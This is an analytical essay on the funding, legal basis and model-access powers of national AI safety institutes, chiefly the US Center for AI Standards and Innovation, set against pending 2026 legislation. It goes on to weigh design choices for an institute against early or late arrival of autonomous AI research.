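The US Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in November 2023, days after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release.

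President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It probably survived because its work fit NIST's general job of measurement, which did not depend on Biden's policy, and because the new administration wanted someone to examine Chinese models.

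The center's British counterpart gets more than eight times as much funding at recent exchange rates. For fiscal 2026, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million on the center, according to Federal Budget IQ. FedScoop reports that the center also received $10 million in each of the two previous years.

Canada gave its institute a fixed sum for five years. The EU's AI Office has legal powers over the companies that make general-purpose AI models, and has been able to fine them since August 2026.

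| | Founded | Legal basis | Money | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | November 2023 | Ministerial decision | About £66 million a year | Voluntary |
| American center | November 2023 | Commerce Department decision | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 | Voluntary agreements |
| Canadian institute | November 2024 | Government decision | C$50 million over five years | Voluntary |
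| EU AI Office | 2024 | Commission decision, with powers from the AI Act | Part of the Commission's budget | Can demand documents and test models |

### The 2026 bills and the 2027 budget

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would put the American center into law. The bill would rename the center again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee added duties to the bill, including standards for AI agents and an assessment of trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own.

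The sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte of California, called his bill's funding "insufficient". He proposed $100 million a year and removing the bill's cap on how many technical experts the center could hire, then withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chairman also wanted more money but did not want the question to endanger the bill.

A broader House draft would also put the center into law, but would block state AI laws for three years (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). It would authorize $100 million a year for the center, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Bipartisan Bill Would Lock In $100M/Year for Federal AI Standards Body*. The sum is larger, but the center's legal status would depend on an argument about states' rights. The 2017 driverless car bill, which would also have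 limited the states, never became law.

Members of Congress are still adding to the agenda. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia wanted a third proposal, the FRONTIER Act, to include rules on containing models because of the attack on Hugging Face (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

Obernolte's bill would authorize funding for the center but not provide it. The White House asked for $27 million for the center in fiscal 2027, up from a base that NIST puts at $11 million (NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*). That is $7 million more than the bill would authorize. Most of the increase would go to rapid testing of American and foreign models. It would create 34 posts, but NIST expects them to provide only 25 full-time workers in the first year because hiring takes time. With the increase, the center would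 publish eight test reports in 2027 instead of four, and 12 a year from 2029 to 2031 instead of five. Those plans assume that the need for testing stops growing in 2029.

The same request would cut NIST as a whole from $1.85 billion to $854 million. Two thirds of the cut consists of one-time projects that members of Congress had added for 2026. Without those projects, the cut is still 28 percent, including a 35 percent cut to biotechnology. The center would presumably want help from NIST's biologists, since the request also gives it more work on biological threats.

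Congress has not settled any of this. In May, a House committee voted 32 to 28 to approve its spending bill (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would provide $725 million for NIST's research, $119 million less than in 2026, according to the committee's Democrats. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. It would give NIST $1.1 billion, but the summary by the committee's Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, gives no figure for the center.

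The government began the year under a stopgap law that runs to 11 December, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026). Such laws generally keep agencies at the previous year's rate, which is about $10 million for the center.

The center's budget has not grown in three years, though almost nobody in this debate opposes it. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, organized a letter asking for more money for NIST's AI work. The 26 organizations that signed it included safety groups, universities and a software trade association. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told the House in July that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", partly because the people it needs can earn much more in industry.

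### What companies promised about safety

Companies have met their deadlines for new models more reliably than their deadlines for safety work. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that month that the team had never received close to that share.

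At Bletchley in November 2023, leading companies agreed that governments should test their most advanced models before release. *Politico* reported in April 2024 that most of them had still not given the British institute pre-release access. By the end of 2024, the British and American institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, so those two companies met the commitment about a year late.

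Some AI companies have also been late to publish safety information. In May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks by an AI summit in February 2025. One of them, xAI, had only a draft ready by then. It missed its own May deadline for the final plan and published it in August. Google pledged in 2023 to publish safety reports on significant new models, but in March 2025 it opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public about three weeks before publishing the model's safety documentation. Google defended this by saying the release was experimental.

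These examples are a selection, and companies have kept other promises. In these cases, the companies had the technical means and the money but chose to put other work first, so the delays do not fit the categories of technical slip or funding slip. The delays were short compared with those in fusion, but a three-week delay matters when millions of people can start using a model on the first day.

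The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from firms they choose. This is close to true for most products, though it overlooks the government institutes' own tests. The paper proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by fees from companies that choose to join, that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. The fees would spare it the yearly budget fight, and assigning auditors would stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. But a company with something to hide could decline to join.

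### Thirty days before release

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary arrangement under which the government could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order does not require companies to get a license. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used its export control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed unavailable until July. OpenAI limited the first release of another model because the government asked it to. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that together these steps amount to licensing.

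The arrangement gives officials leverage, but companies cannot easily predict how officials will use it. Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreign rivals, so the law gives little guidance on how safe a model has to be. The 30 days are also counted back from a release date that the company sets, so a company that uses a powerful model only for its own research has no date to count from.

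### Two tests of an institute's design

Suppose officials in 2026 expect AI to be able to carry out a whole AI research project without human help by 2030, and build an institute to prepare for it. The table shows how the main design choices would fare if AI reaches that point early, in 2027, or late, in 2033.

| Choice | Arrives in 2033 | Arrives in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Founded by law | Hard to close, but easy to starve | Can have legal powers ready; slow to change |
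| Founded by a minister | Easy to close or redirect | Quick to redirect |
| Annual money | Shrinks as interest fades | Rises a year or more too late |
| Multi-year money | Keeps the staff together | Too small unless it includes a reserve |
| Mission is measurement | Useful work in the meantime | Methods ready, but perhaps for the wrong danger |
| Mission is one forecast danger | Looks like a false alarm | Well prepared if the forecast named the right danger |
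| Voluntary access | Companies lose interest | Weakest when a company is in a hurry |
| Legal access | Rarely needed | Works at once |
| Fixed term | May close before 2033 | Still open |
| Permanent | Still open, but may have drifted | Still open |

Ministers can set up or change an institute quickly when it rests on their decision rather than on a law. Sunak's government went from announcing a taskforce to opening an institute in about seven months, and Kyle changed its priorities with a speech. This flexibility is valuable in the early case but a weakness in the late case, because a new minister can close an institute after a few quiet years, much as a new British government canceled the Edinburgh supercomputer in 2024.

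A law gives an institute only limited protection against cuts. The US Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations had a legal mandate and still lost most of its staff in 2025, and the 1980 fusion act did not stop fusion's budget from falling. A law is more useful for granting powers that a minister cannot create alone, such as the right to examine a model. Having those powers in place matters most in the early case, when there would be no time to pass a law.

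Annual budgets rise slowly in practice, even in a fast-moving field, although legislators can raise them every year. American agencies draft their requests more than a year before the money starts. If the capability arrived in spring 2027, the request for fiscal 2028 would already be finished, and the first regular budget to take it into account would begin in October 2028. Congress can pass emergency money sooner, but the center's budget stayed flat at $10 million through three years of rapid progress, which is not encouraging.

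If the technology arrives late, annual funding works even worse, as US fusion researchers found in the 1980s. Britain's promise of level funding to the end of the decade would work better, although it ends three years before 2033 and later governments can revise it. If the technology arrives early, level funding alone would not be enough. A reserve that ministers could release when results on the institute's own tests crossed a published threshold would cover both cases. It would cost little if the technology came late, because it would not be spent.

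The National Ignition Facility survived its missed deadline largely because weapons scientists needed the laser anyway. Similarly, if AI advances more slowly than forecast, an institute set up to measure what AI systems can do will still be useful, because companies, courts and other agencies can use its measurements of existing systems. An institute founded only to stop autonomous AI research would have to explain every year why the danger had not appeared. The magnetic fusion program avoided this problem by changing its mission, but its engineering work suffered.

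An institute that only measures would struggle more if the technology arrives early, because measuring every risk equally could leave it unprepared for the most important one. Britain's list of cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, crime and autonomous systems is a reasonable compromise, since the institute can already test for each of them. Defining the job as measurement does not keep politics out. NIST's 2027 budget request links $5 million of the center's new money to promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values", which is much harder to measure than whether a model can break into a computer.

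**Voluntary or legal access.** If the technology is late, voluntary access may be good enough, because companies gain free expert testing and have little to lose. If it arrives early, the leading company has more to lose from testing because it is ahead of its rivals and wants to move quickly. California could stop Cruise's driverless cars quickly because the company needed the state's permission to operate. Britain's six-week deadline for licensing authorities has done little because talks can drag on before the six weeks begin. An access rule should therefore start from an event the company cannot postpone, such as the end of training or the first internal use.

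**Fixed term or permanence.** A fixed term lets a government close a program without calling it a failure, as Japan did with its Fifth Generation project. But in the late case, a five-year safety institute founded in 2026 would close in 2031, two years before it was needed. American speech research waited eight years for large-scale funding to return, and a similar gap in safety work would be more dangerous. Obernolte's bill would make the center permanent, but its authorized funding would end in September 2032, also before the late case arrives. Congress often keeps funding programs whose authorization has lapsed, so that date would be a reason to review the center, not necessarily to close it.

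In both cases, the best arrangement is a permanent body whose legal function is measurement, with multi-year funding that includes a reserve, legal access, and a list of dangers that ministers can revise each year. Most of this costs little, but companies would fight the legal access, which neither Britain nor the United States has written into law.

### Objections to building for the long term

A fair criticism is that an institute designed to last will also last if it does its job badly. ITER's members tolerated an official date that could not be met, partly because the project was hard to leave. A safety institute is easier to leave, but a weak one could do more harm than having no institute if companies and the public took its approval as proof of safety.

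The usual remedy is outside review, and earlier reviews of AI research show how much the method matters. ALPAC published measurements that critics could dispute, while Lighthill gave them almost nothing to check. NIST proposes to judge its center by how many reports it publishes, which would reward many easy tests over a few hard ones. A better measure would be how often the institute's testers find a dangerous ability that outside experts have hidden in a model. Reviewers could also record how many days of access the institute had before each release and whether any company changed its plans because of a finding.

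Another objection is that a mission set in law can become outdated as the field changes. The American biofuel law kept its original targets long after officials knew that the industry could not meet them. Drafters can avoid most of this problem by writing the institute's function into the law without listing specific dangers. Parts of Obernolte's bill do the opposite. The committee's amendments name this year's concerns, such as AI agents. The cap on expert staff is in effect a forecast of how much testing the country will need, although the people who set it say they do not know.

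The British institute tested major models before release even though companies had no legal duty to cooperate. Some of its defenders might argue that the absence of a law helped, since companies cooperate more readily with scientists than with regulators. The argument has some merit, but the evidence comes from years when companies wanted governments' goodwill and none of them had a model whose release officials might try to stop. The export control episode of June 2026 suggests that a government without a clear access law may still intervene, using whatever power it already has.

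The strongest objection is that companies' cooperation matters more than money. An institute with £66 million but no access to unreleased models could test only what the public already has, and a dangerous model could do harm before the institute tested it. Ten times the budget would not get the American center a model that a company declined to share. Of the five design choices, legal access makes the greatest difference in the early case.

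An institute still needs both money and access to models. The experts who reviewed the US Army's self-driving system in 2011 had only ten days and ran no field tests. A team that received a frontier model for 30 days without enough engineers or computing power would be similarly limited. The skills also take years to build, so an institute that waits for legal access before hiring will not be able to use that access when it comes. Britain has spent three years building a team, but that team relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily. The United States has found a way to make companies cooperate, but its center still has the same budget it had in 2024.
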